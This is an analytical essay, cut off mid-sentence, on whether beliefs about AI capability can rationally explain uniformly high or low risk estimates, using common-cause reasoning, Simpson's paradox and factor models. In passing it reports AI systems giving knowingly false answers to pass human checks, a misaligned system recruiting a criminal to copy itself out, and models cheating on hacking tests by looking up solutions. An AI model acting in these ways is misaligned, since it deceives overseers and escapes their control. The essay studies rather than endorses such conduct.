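# AI capability as a common cause of uniformly high or low AI risk estimates

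## Why uniform AI risk estimates look suspicious, and the defence from capability

People who estimate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate several of them separately, such as the chance that someone uses AI to build a weapon and the chance that AI systems escape human control. Some people's estimates are uniform, meaning that they are all higher or all lower than other people's. One defence of uniform estimates appeals to capability, or what AI systems can do at a given date. If every danger grows as AI becomes more capable, a single belief about how capable AI will become can reasonably raise or lower all of a person's estimates together.

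Ruth and Owen are two invented forecasters. Ruth gives a 20% chance that AI systems take control from humanity this century, a 15% chance that a dictator uses AI to seize lasting power, and a 15% chance that rivalry between states armed with AI ends in a catastrophe nobody wanted. Owen gives each outcome a 1% chance.

Ruth's first two numbers seem to conflict. A runaway AI is one that nobody can control, while a dictator who rules through AI needs a system that obeys him. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats this tension as a tradeoff at the centre of AI safety. Evidence that AI is hard to control should raise Ruth's fear of runaway AI and lower her fear of dictators who command it, and evidence that AI is easy to control should do the opposite. It seems that someone who followed the evidence on control would end up with one high number and one low one. Ruth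 therefore seems simply frightened of AI, and Owen seems to have decided in advance that the whole subject is overblown.

Philosophers have developed a general version of this suspicion about party politics. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi considers nine questions that divide Americans, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun control. Answering one does not commit anyone to an answer on the others, yet the answers cluster. In a survey of 406 people, one underlying factor accounted for 44% of the variation. Joshi argues that if one camp is right about everything, the other must be wrong about everything, which is much worse than guessing. Joshi finds it hard to think of a psychological mechanism that would lead people to the wrong answer on so many separate subjects. It is more likely, on this argument, that members of both camps formed their views in some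 way that has little to do with truth, and they should lower their confidence.

The AI case looks worse than the political one. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* defines two questions as unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. Questions about abortion and the minimum wage are plausibly unrelated in this sense. The risks of runaway AI and AI-backed dictatorship seem to be negatively related, which is worse for Ruth than if they were unrelated, because a reason to worry about one is apparently a reason to worry less about the other.

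Hedden himself thinks clustering is no sign of irrationality. In his model, independent thinkers are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong on every question. With three questions and a 60% chance of getting each one right, a thinker gets all three right 21.6% of the time, and produces any particular pattern with a single mistake only 14.4% of the time. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and any second cluster consists of people copying an opinion leader. This argument could defend at most one of Ruth and Owen, and it assumes that whether a thinker gets one question right is independent of whether they get the others right.

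The defence from capability denies that the risk estimates are separate, and Joshi leaves room for it. He imagines an engineer who plans a moon landing using the wrong figure for lunar gravity, 2.62 metres per second squared instead of 1.62. All her calculations come out wrong, and the one mistaken figure explains why, without any strange psychological story. The fewer independent principles a cluster of beliefs rests on, the weaker Joshi's challenge becomes, and if there is only one, the clustering raises no special problem. It remains to be seen whether beliefs about capability can serve as that shared principle for AI risk.

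### The kinds of risk

Misuse risk is the chance of serious harm from people deliberately using AI to cause it or to seize power. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. Its definition of misuse covers only users who act against the developer's wishes, which leaves out a government or company that builds a system and uses it against everyone else. The wider definition is better here because Ruth's dictator may well own the system he rules with.

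Misalignment risk is the chance that AI systems cause serious harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The same paper gives the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows to be false but that are good enough to pass human checking. Ruth's runaway AI is the extreme case of misalignment.

Structural risk is the chance of serious harm from competition, incentives or institutions, with no single actor at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for adding this perspective when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused an AI system and no system had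 malfunctioned.

Accidents from plain error often count as a fourth kind of risk. Shah and colleagues call them mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead treat accidents as making the other kinds of risk worse. There is no settled list, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews frameworks with two, three, four and six headings and finds the choice among them fairly subjective. Plain error is best kept separate in this argument because a more capable system should make fewer such mistakes, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies.

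The kinds of risk also overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which involves both misalignment and misuse. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction because, once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. Because of this overlap, a forecaster may count the same scenario under two headings, and her two estimates will then rise and fall together whatever she believes about capability.

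### Common causes

Ice cream sales and drownings both rise on hot days, although neither affects the other. Heat is a common cause, meaning a factor that influences two things and so makes them vary together. Among days of the same temperature, ice cream sales should no longer help predict drownings.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this pattern into a principle in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. His short version, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, is that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". The longer version, as it appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), concerns two events A and B that occur together more often than they would by chance:

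P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

If A does not cause B and B does not cause A, then some earlier event C causes both. C makes each of them more probable, and once we know whether C happened, A and B are independent:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation holds when C is absent. Reichenbach's term for this is that C "screens off" A from B.

His own example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights. Instead, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, and the shared restaurant accounts for the whole difference.

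To apply this to Ruth and Owen, let A be the event that a person picked at random gives a high estimate for misalignment, and B the event that the same person gives a high estimate for misuse. The proposed common cause, C, is that the person expects very capable AI. If C alone explained the correlation between A and B, then among people who agree about capability, someone's misalignment estimate would not help predict their misuse estimate. If the tension over control also matters, the two estimates should be negatively correlated within that group, even though they are positively correlated in the whole population.

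All of this concerns correlation across people, meaning that those who give a higher estimate for one risk tend to give a higher estimate for another. Correlation across outcomes is the tendency of two harms to occur together in the possible futures that one person considers. Ruth may think that runaway AI and an AI-backed dictator would largely rule each other out. Her estimates of 20% and 15% would still be consistent, because the two harms can occur in different futures. Much of the apparent contradiction in uniform estimates comes from confusing these two correlations.

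Critics of Reichenbach's principle offer a counterexample that bears on AI. A dart's landing in one region of a dartboard is correlated with its landing in another that overlaps it, but if the throw is truly random, no earlier cause explains the correlation. The usual response is to restrict the principle to distinct events. Kinds of AI risk are not always distinct, as the system that recruits a criminal shows, so some of the correlation between people's estimates may come from overlapping definitions rather than a common cause.

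### The defence in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Misuse risk, misalignment risk and structural risk each rise with capability.
2. People differ about how capable AI will become.
3. Those differences are large beside people's differences about what a given level of capability would lead to.
4. At a fixed level of capability, the negative links between risks are too weak to cancel the effect.

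Therefore careful people, each reasoning well from their own evidence, would often hold uniform estimates.

Grey and Segerie assert the first premise when they write that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks." They argue that AI removes bottlenecks to misuse, so one determined person might do what used to take a team of experts. On misalignment, Shah and colleagues point out that people find a system harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed their own. These arguments give reason to expect risk to rise with capability, but they do not establish how steeply, and Grey and Segerie present their graph of risk against capability only as an illustration.

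Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is much easier to doubt. It compares how much people differ in how capable they expect AI to be with how much they differ in their conditional estimates, the probabilities they give to harms assuming that AI reaches a stated level of capability. If Owen assumes that AI will outperform people at every kind of intellectual work by 2040 and still gives every harm a 1% probability, his disagreement with Ruth doesn't come from different expectations about capability.

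*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some evidence on where such disagreements lie. The researchers used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled all the others. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

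The study found more causal disagreements than disagreements over forecasts, but this is not clear evidence against the third premise, because the study's categories don't match the premise neatly. One of the most common optimistic arguments classed as causal is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a belief about capability. A forecast can also be about laws or markets rather than capability. The study shows that both kinds of disagreement are common, but it doesn't measure how much each disagreement changes a person's probability.

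Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a guest in the study, is a real example of a forecaster like Owen. He dismissed rogue superintelligence, AI-made bioweapons and AI persuasion attacks as overstated. Some of his reasons are about capability, in particular that it will arrive gradually. Others assume that AI will be quite capable. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that filters out hostile persuasion, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. A belief that defences generally keep up with attacks can lower several estimates at once, just as a belief that AI will stay weak can. So capability is not the only reasonable common cause, and a forecaster with uniform estimates might be reasonable even if the third premise is false.

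Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's views with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, and found three root disagreements. One was about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four further disagreements depended on that forecast. This comes closer to supporting the defence, but it covers only one pair of speakers, and the forecast concerns the pace of progress more than its end point.

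The fourth premise is needed because of the tension over control. If Ruth were certain that nobody could control a powerful AI, her belief in powerful AI would raise her estimate for takeover but not her estimate for dictatorship. Uniform estimates require enough uncertainty about control that more capability adds to both dangers.

### "Can be rational" and "is the explanation"

It is easy to confuse the claim that uniform estimates can be rational with the claim that beliefs about capability explain the uniform estimates people actually hold. An argument from premises can support the first claim, which is that sound reasoning can lead from evidence about capability to estimates that are all high or all low. Only data about people can support the second, because it concerns how they came to hold their opinions.

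The first can be true without the second. Joshi gives the example of libertarians and Marxists, whose political views might all follow from one core principle. That exempts them from his challenge, but a person may still hold such views irrationally, for instance because a charismatic orator professes them. Ruth might be able to recite the four premises but have taken all three of her numbers from people she admires. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that a factor can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

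Even a correct explanation of the general pattern may not apply to an individual case. On a night when both actors in the troupe are ill, the chance that they ate bad food is about 88%, so on roughly one such night in eight they are ill for another reason. Similarly, beliefs about capability could explain most of the uniformity in a population without having influenced Owen's numbers.

Conversely, Ruth's belief about capability may really drive her estimates, but she may have no good grounds for it. Like Joshi's engineer, she would then be consistent but wrong throughout for the same reason.

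The main rival explanation is general worry, a person's tendency to rate all dangers high or low. Asking about dangers unrelated to AI can help distinguish the two explanations. If Ruth also gives unusually high odds to a catastrophic volcanic eruption, her beliefs about AI capability cannot explain that estimate.

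## How one belief about capability moves several risk estimates together

Suppose a forecaster considers only two futures, one in which AI becomes highly capable by some date and one in which it does not. Let p be the probability she gives to high capability. For each harm she also has two conditional estimates: q_high, the probability of the harm if capability is high, and q_low, its probability if capability is low. Her overall estimate, r, is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each future is:

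r = p × q_high + (1 − p) × q_low

The same equation can be rearranged:

r = q_low + p × (q_high − q_low)

Her estimate is q_low when p is 0, and it rises with p. The larger the difference between the two conditional estimates, the faster it rises. This difference is the risk's sensitivity to capability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a misuse catastrophe has a 10% chance if AI capability is high and a 1% chance if it is low. For a misalignment catastrophe, she puts the chances at 12% and 0.5%. If she gives high capability a 60% chance, her overall estimates are 6.4% for misuse and 7.4% for misalignment. A second forecaster agrees with all four conditional estimates but gives high capability only a 10% chance, so his overall estimates are 1.9% and 1.65%. Their disagreement about capability alone makes both of her overall estimates several times higher than his.

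If everybody shared the same conditional estimates and differed only in p, every estimate would be a straight-line function of p. Across people, any two estimates that rise with capability would then have a correlation of +1, the maximum, while one that rises and one that falls would have a correlation of −1, the minimum. The risk of AI blunders may fall as capability rises. If the chance of a disastrous blunder is 4% when capability is low and 2% when it is high, the first forecaster's estimate is 2.8% and the second's is 3.8%. The first forecaster is then more worried than the second about misuse and misalignment but less worried about blunders. So expecting powerful AI leads to uniformly high estimates only for harms that powerful AI makes more likely.

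### Adding disagreement about control

The model so far leaves out the tension over control, which was the reason for suspecting Ruth in the first place. To put it in, let g be the probability that humans keep control of highly capable AI. Assume for simplicity that both harms require high capability, that serious misuse also requires human control, and that a misalignment catastrophe requires the loss of it. Each harm has a 20% chance of happening once its conditions hold. Then:

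misuse estimate = 0.2 × p × g

misalignment estimate = 0.2 × p × (1 − g)

Now take four people, one for each combination of a low or high p with a low or high g.

| Chance of high capability (p) | Chance humans keep control (g) | Misuse estimate | Misalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 8.4% | 3.6% |

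The two people with a p of 0.1 each have misuse and misalignment estimates that add up to 2%, and the two with a p of 0.6 each have estimates that add up to 12%. Because the total is the same within each pair, confidence in control raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other, and the correlation between the two estimates is −1. Over all four people, however, the correlation is +0.36, because both people who expect highly capable AI give higher estimates for both harms than either of the people who don't.

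This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses once the population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of infected people died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. A positive association can vanish or reverse in both of two groups only if one group tends to have higher values of both variables. Here the people who expect high capability have higher average estimates for both harms, so the positive association appears when the two pairs are combined.

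The reversal also depends on how much people disagree about control. With g at 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.3 or 0.7, the correlation over all four people falls to −0.03, and with g at 0.1 or 0.9 it falls to −0.31. The fourth premise of the defence, that the negative links between risks are too weak to cancel the effect of capability, therefore depends on how much people disagree about capability relative to control. In this example, a sixfold disagreement about capability outweighs a moderate disagreement about control but not an extreme one.

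The correlation is an imperfect measure of uniformity, though. When g is 0.2 or 0.8, it is slightly negative, but the two people who expect capable AI still have higher estimates for both harms than the two who don't. Their misuse estimates are 2.4% and 9.6%, while the other two have estimates of 0.4% and 1.6%. The misalignment estimates are the same numbers with each pair reversed. The correlation is close to zero because the two people who expect capable AI disagree so much about each harm.

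Ruth probably resembles the person in the third row of the table, who expects powerful AI and doubts that anyone will control it. Those doubts lower that person's misuse estimate, but it is still 3.6%, compared with 1.4% for the person in the second row, who expects weak AI and trusts human control. So someone can think that AI will probably escape control and still have good reason to worry about dictators more than most people do.

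### The same harms across people and across futures

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For each case, take how far each quantity is from its own average, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all the cases. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1. The law of total covariance, which Champ and Sills (2022), in *The Generalized Law of Total Covariance*, extend to any number of background variables, splits a covariance into two parts using a third variable X:

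Cov(Y1, Y2) = E[Cov(Y1, Y2 | X)] + Cov(E[Y1 | X], E[Y2 | X])

E stands for an average. The first term is the average covariance among cases that share a value of X, and the second is the covariance between the group averages.

In the four-person example, the cases are people, Y1 and Y2 are their two estimates in percentage points, and X is p. The covariance is −0.16 within the pair who expect weak AI and −5.76 within the pair who expect capable AI, averaging −2.96. For both harms, the average estimate is 1% in the first pair and 6% in the second, and these averages have a covariance of +6.25. The total covariance is +3.29, which is positive because disagreement about capability raises it more than disagreement about control lowers it.

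The same law applies to the possible futures one person considers. Let Y1 be 1 in futures with a misuse catastrophe and 0 in the rest, let Y2 be the same for misalignment, and let X be the level of capability. Suppose the forecaster whose estimates were 6.4% and 7.4% is sure that the two catastrophes will never both happen, perhaps because whichever came first would prevent the other. Y1 × Y2 is then 0 in every future, so the covariance is 0 − 0.064 × 0.074, or about −0.0047. Differences in capability contribute +0.0025 to this total, because both harms are more likely when capability is high. The covariance within levels of capability contributes −0.0072, because at any given level the harms exclude each other.

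She therefore considers the two events negatively correlated. The forecaster who gives high capability a 10% chance may be equally sure that the events exclude each other, yet his estimates of 1.9% and 1.65% are both lower than hers. The events are negatively correlated across outcomes, even though the estimates of their probabilities are positively correlated across forecasters.

Estimates of single harms also don't show how the forecaster thinks the harms are related. Suppose she instead thought that, at any given level of capability, one catastrophe didn't make the other more or less likely. Her estimates would still be 6.4% and 7.4%, but the covariance would be +0.0025. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 13.1%, compared with 13.8% if the two never occur together. A survey needs a question about the chance of both harms happening to find out whether someone thinks they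 tend to occur together.

Psychologists face a similar difference between comparing people and following one person. People who answer test questions faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but anyone who hurries makes more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, use this example to warn against assuming that a pattern across people also holds within each person. Likewise, Ruth can be more worried than Owen about both runaway AI and dictators, even though a discovery about how to control AI would move her two estimates in opposite directions.

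### How large a gap capability can explain

Because r is a weighted average of q_low and q_high, it lies between them. If two people share both conditional estimates, one person's overall estimate can therefore be at most q_high/q_low times the other's. In the earlier example, this limit is 10 for misuse and 24 for misalignment. The two forecasters differ by factors of only 3.4 and 4.5, because neither is certain about capability.

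A stricter limit takes their uncertainty into account. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce an observed association. An early case was the association between smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a general limit that carries over to forecasters. Let a be the ratio of the two people's values of p, and let b be q_high/q_low. Then:

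ratio of their estimates ≤ (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

When a and b are fixed, the ratio of the estimates grows as both values of p grow, and is largest when the higher p reaches 1 and the lower is 1/a. The more worried person's estimate is then q_high, and dividing it by the other person's estimate gives the formula. If a is 6 and b is 10, the ratio is at most 4.

The limit is never larger than a or b. So if one person gives high capability a 60% chance and another gives it 30%, this disagreement can at most double a risk estimate, however dangerous they both think capable AI would be. Any larger difference must come from their conditional estimates.

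Ruth's estimate for AI takeover is 20 times Owen's. For capability to account for the whole difference, her p must be at least 20 times his, and their shared q_high must be at least 20 times their shared q_low. By the same formula, at least one of these two ratios must also be about 39.5 or more.

Suppose Ruth gives high capability an 80% chance and Owen gives it 2%. Both think takeover has a 24.9% chance if capability is high and a 0.5% chance if it is low. Ruth's overall estimate for takeover is then 20% and Owen's is 1%. For dictatorship and for catastrophic rivalry, she estimates 15% and he estimates 1%, which fits shared conditional estimates of 18.6% and 0.6%. Their disagreement about capability can therefore account for all six overall estimates, but it is an extreme disagreement. If Owen gave high capability even a 10% chance, Ruth's probability for it could be at most ten times his.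 Her risk estimates are 15 to 20 times his, so capability could no longer explain the whole gap on any of the three risks.

### When people's conditional estimates differ

Real people do not share their conditional estimates exactly, and the third premise of the defence is that they differ less about these than about capability. The model can show how much this matters. Take harms that cannot happen without high capability, so that r is just p × q_high, and take logarithms so that disagreements count as ratios. Suppose also that people's values of q_high for different harms are unrelated to one another and to p, and vary equally for each harm. Then the correlation across people between the logarithms of any two risk estimates is:

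V_p / (V_p + V_q)

V_p is the variance of log p across people, and V_q is the variance of log q_high. If people disagree equally about capability and about its consequences, the correlation is 0.5. If their disagreement about capability, measured by standard deviation, is twice as large as their disagreement about consequences, the correlation is 0.8. If it is half as large, the correlation is 0.2. The third premise can therefore hold to different degrees, and a population could satisfy it well enough to produce a moderate correlation but not one near +1.

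The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues gives some reason to expect both sorts of disagreement. Forecasts made up only 11% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk, and causal claims 29%, but both caused more than their share of the root disagreements. However, counts of disagreements don't measure variance. The direct way to measure V_q is to ask people for conditional estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked eight superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, for conditional forecasts of human extinction from AI.

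### Four tests

The model makes predictions that general worry does not make, or makes less naturally.

If beliefs about capability cause the correlation between estimates of different risks, that correlation should disappear among people who agree about capability, or turn negative, as it does within each pair in the four-person example. If the correlation is about as strong among these people as in the whole population, beliefs about capability are not causing it.

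A weaker positive correlation among such people is harder to interpret, because a survey may have measured their beliefs about capability too crudely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reichenbach's principle explains that if a common cause has many possible values, sorting them into two groups may not remove the correlation between its effects. Suppose two people both give a 60% chance to AI at least as capable as human experts. If AI reaches that level, one expects it to stop there and the other expects it to go far beyond. Both think that the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% with weaker AI, 8% with expert-level AI and 12% with AI far beyond it, and that the chance of catastrophic misalignment is 0.5%, 4% and 20%. The first person's estimates are 5.2% for misuse and 2.6% for misalignment, and the second's are 7.6% and 12.2%. They disagree only about capability, but a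 survey that asked only about expert-level AI would record them as agreeing about it.

A second common cause, such as LeCun's belief that defences generally keep up with attacks, would also leave risk estimates positively correlated after accounting for the measured belief about capability. So a remaining correlation shows that the measured belief is not the full explanation, but it does not show that the rest is irrational.

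The model also predicts that people's estimates will differ most for the risks most sensitive to capability. In the two-future model with shared conditional estimates, the gap between two people's estimates is the difference in their p multiplied by the risk's sensitivity. The forecasters with p at 0.6 and 0.1 differ by 4.5 percentage points on misuse (sensitivity 9 points) and by 5.75 points on misalignment (sensitivity 11.5 points). On a harm with a 20% chance at low capability and a 22% chance at high capability, they would differ by only one point. If general worry led one of them to double all of his estimates, the gap would be largest on that harm because its probability is the highest.

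The harms most sensitive to AI capability are often also the ones with the least history to learn from, and people may disagree more about them for that reason alone. A wide spread in estimates of AI takeover risk is therefore weak evidence by itself that the disagreement comes from different beliefs about capability. A better test would be to find a harm that is just as speculative but barely depends on AI capability, and see whether estimates of it vary less.

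Estimates of risks unrelated to AI should not move with the AI estimates. For a volcanic eruption, q_high equals q_low, so p drops out of the equation. Many other global dangers are less suitable for this test. Capable AI could make an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, for example, so someone who expects such AI may have good reason to raise those estimates too.

One survey suggests that something broader than beliefs about capability influences public concern about AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found that adults who were more concerned about AI also tended to be more concerned about driving safety in their communities, which it attributes to people's general worldviews. However, the survey measured concern rather than probability estimates, and most respondents were presumably not making forecasts like Ruth's and Owen's. Beliefs about capability could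 still account for part of the pattern, since they and general worry can both push AI estimates in the same direction.

News about capability should move all of a person's AI estimates at once, and in fixed proportions. If the forecaster with a p of 0.1 sees a striking demonstration and raises p to 0.3, his misuse estimate should rise from 1.9% to 3.7% and his misalignment estimate from 1.65% to 3.95%. These increases, 1.8 and 2.3 points, are in the same ratio as the two sensitivities. News about control should instead raise one estimate and lower the other.

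Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, found that differences in how professional forecasters respond to public information add to their disagreement about inflation. Such differences are a smaller problem for the test than they may seem, because each person's estimates should still move in proportion to that person's own sensitivities. This holds even if one person raises p by 20 points after a demonstration and another raises it by two.

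A bigger difficulty is that news is rarely about capability alone. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without being told to, the incident is evidence about both capability and propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. A forecaster might then be right to raise her misalignment estimate by much more than the model predicts. Better scores on a mathematics test would be closer to evidence about capability alone.

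### The one-factor model and its limits

Researchers who study many correlated answers often use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could account for the correlations. With a single unobserved variable, the model in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, is:

X_i = λ_i × η + ε_i

X_i is a person's answer to question i, rescaled so that each question's answers have mean 0 and variance 1. The factor η is the person's position on the unobserved variable. The loading λ_i is how strongly answers to question i depend on that variable, and ε_i is everything else that affects the answer.

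The capability model is a special case in which the X's are risk estimates and η is p, rescaled in the same way. If everyone had the same conditional estimates, every loading would be +1 or −1 and ε_i would always be zero. Disagreements about them bring the loadings closer to zero.

If the ε's are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings. Three questions are enough to work out the loadings. Suppose the correlation is 0.56 between misuse and misalignment estimates, 0.48 between misuse and structural estimates, and 0.42 between misalignment and structural estimates. The loadings are then 0.8 for misuse, 0.7 for misalignment and 0.6 for structural risk (or all three with a minus sign). Three loadings can always be found that fit three correlations like these exactly, so three questions can't test the model. Four questions can, because the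 model then has to fit six correlations with only four loadings.

A risk's loading doesn't measure its sensitivity, because rescaling removes the size of the differences between people's estimates. A risk on which everyone's estimates lie within half a percentage point can have as high a loading as one on which they range from 1% to 50%. A test of whether the spread is widest for the most sensitive risks therefore has to use the original estimates.

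Even an excellent fit would not show that η is a belief about capability, because the equation does not specify what the factor represents. If each person multiplied a standard set of risk estimates by their general level of anxiety, the answers would fit a one-factor model perfectly, but the factor would be anxiety.

There may not be a common cause. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that three different mechanisms can produce exactly the same pattern of correlations among yes-or-no answers. One is a common cause. Another is that the answers influence each other, as when someone who becomes convinced that AI could escape control starts to find other AI disasters easier to believe. The third is selection. If podcasts prefer guests who are either alarmed by everything or relaxed about everything, the guests' opinions will be correlated even if those opinions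 are unrelated in the population the guests come from. If a survey records answers only once, researchers cannot tell these mechanisms apart by comparing how well models of them fit the data.

Even when a single factor describes the differences between people, each person's thinking may be more complicated. Kievit and colleagues describe simulations in which every individual varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-factor model adequately fitted data from the whole population at a single point in time. Ruth could have separate, changeable opinions about capability, control and politics even if a survey of people like her produced one factor.

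VanderWeele and Vansteelandt test for a single shared factor by using information from outside the set of answers. If an event affects the answers only through the factor, it must change each answer in proportion to that answer's loading on the factor. An event that changes one answer but not another therefore cannot be acting only through a single shared factor. They applied this reasoning to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire that researchers usually treat as measuring one underlying quantity, and compared the earlier answers of people who later died with those of people who survived. The differences were strong evidence that the causal effects do not all run through a single underlying variable.

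The prediction that news about capability moves estimates in fixed proportions follows from the same rule, and an experiment could use that rule to test whether such news works by making people more worried in general. Researchers could show a random half of their participants new evidence of rapid AI progress, then ask everyone about the risks from AI and from volcanoes. Suppose the volcano estimates loaded substantially on the same factor as the AI estimates. If that factor is general worry, and the evidence makes people more worried, it should raise the volcano estimates too. If the evidence raised only the AI estimates, it must have worked in some other way, and a change in beliefs about capability would be the obvious candidate.

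## How misuse and misalignment risk depend on what AI can do

A forecaster who expects powerful AI might mean AI that is good at nearly everything, has one dangerous skill, improves very fast, or controls a lot of the world. The defence of uniform estimates assumes that AI risks rise with capability, and the two-future model treated capability as one quantity that ends up high or low. If misuse risk depended on one kind of capability and misalignment risk on another, a single belief could raise both estimates only if the two kinds tended to go together.

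### Whether ability is one thing

Researchers measure what AI models can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to account for models' scores on many benchmarks with a single number per model. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and fitted this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

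C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A single number summarized benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

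Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers specialise.

This unevenness matters more for choosing between today's models than for forecasting. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so differences in specialism could easily determine which was better at a given job. But the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. Five years at that pace would add 2.75 units, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who thinks the trend will continue has reason to expect AI to get better at hacking, biology and long-term planning together, even if not equally.

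The evidence covers only abilities that have benchmarks. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that technical ability and the ability to find one's way around an organisation are separate dimensions. An AI system that sabotaged a company from within, or helped a general take over a government, would presumably need both.

Benchmark scores can also reflect both what a model can do and what it tends to do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for instance by looking up published solutions. A model's score can therefore rise because it has become better at hacking or more willing to cheat.

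The speed of AI progress affects risk separately from the level of capability AI reaches. Suppose two people agree about what AI will be able to do in 2040, but one expects steady progress and the other expects most of it to come in a few months of 2039. The second person should worry more about both misuse and misalignment, because defenders and safety researchers would have less time to learn from weaker systems. People who expect faster progress from now on will usually also expect more capable AI at any given date, so beliefs about speed and level should tend to push risk estimates in the same direction.

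### Capability and power

Another objection is that capability is the wrong variable. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that talk of "superintelligence" conflates "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), where power means the ability to change the world. Humans have a great deal of power, which they owe much more to tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge than to raw intelligence. A brilliant AI system with no money, no access to machinery and no permission to act would have little power, and people who use AI as a tool would gain power themselves.

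In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the two computer scientists say that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. They also tell readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 is no reason to agree with them.

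Owen could hold this view, accepting Ruth's forecast of what AI will be able to do but still giving every harm a 1% chance because he doubts that people will hand AI systems much power. The common cause of his low estimates would then be a belief about power rather than a belief about capability. In the model, this would appear as a difference in conditional estimates, which should be relatively small according to the third premise of the defence.

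Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability matters. They plan to track when AI agents cross capability thresholds in various fields, and they describe those thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for real-world impact. Capability also helps determine how much power an AI system has, since people have more reason to give money, access and authority to a system that can use them well. The disagreement is about how quickly people would do so. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on a different claim, that people can control AI systems without first aligning them and that this does not look especially hard. Someone who found that claim implausible could accept everything they say about slow adoption and still be quite worried about misalignment.

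### Misuse as attempts, help and defences

Misuse risk depends on how many people try to cause serious harm, how likely each is to manage it with AI's help, and how well defences work. Suppose n people try, each has a probability s of carrying out an attack, and defences fail to stop an attack with probability d. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

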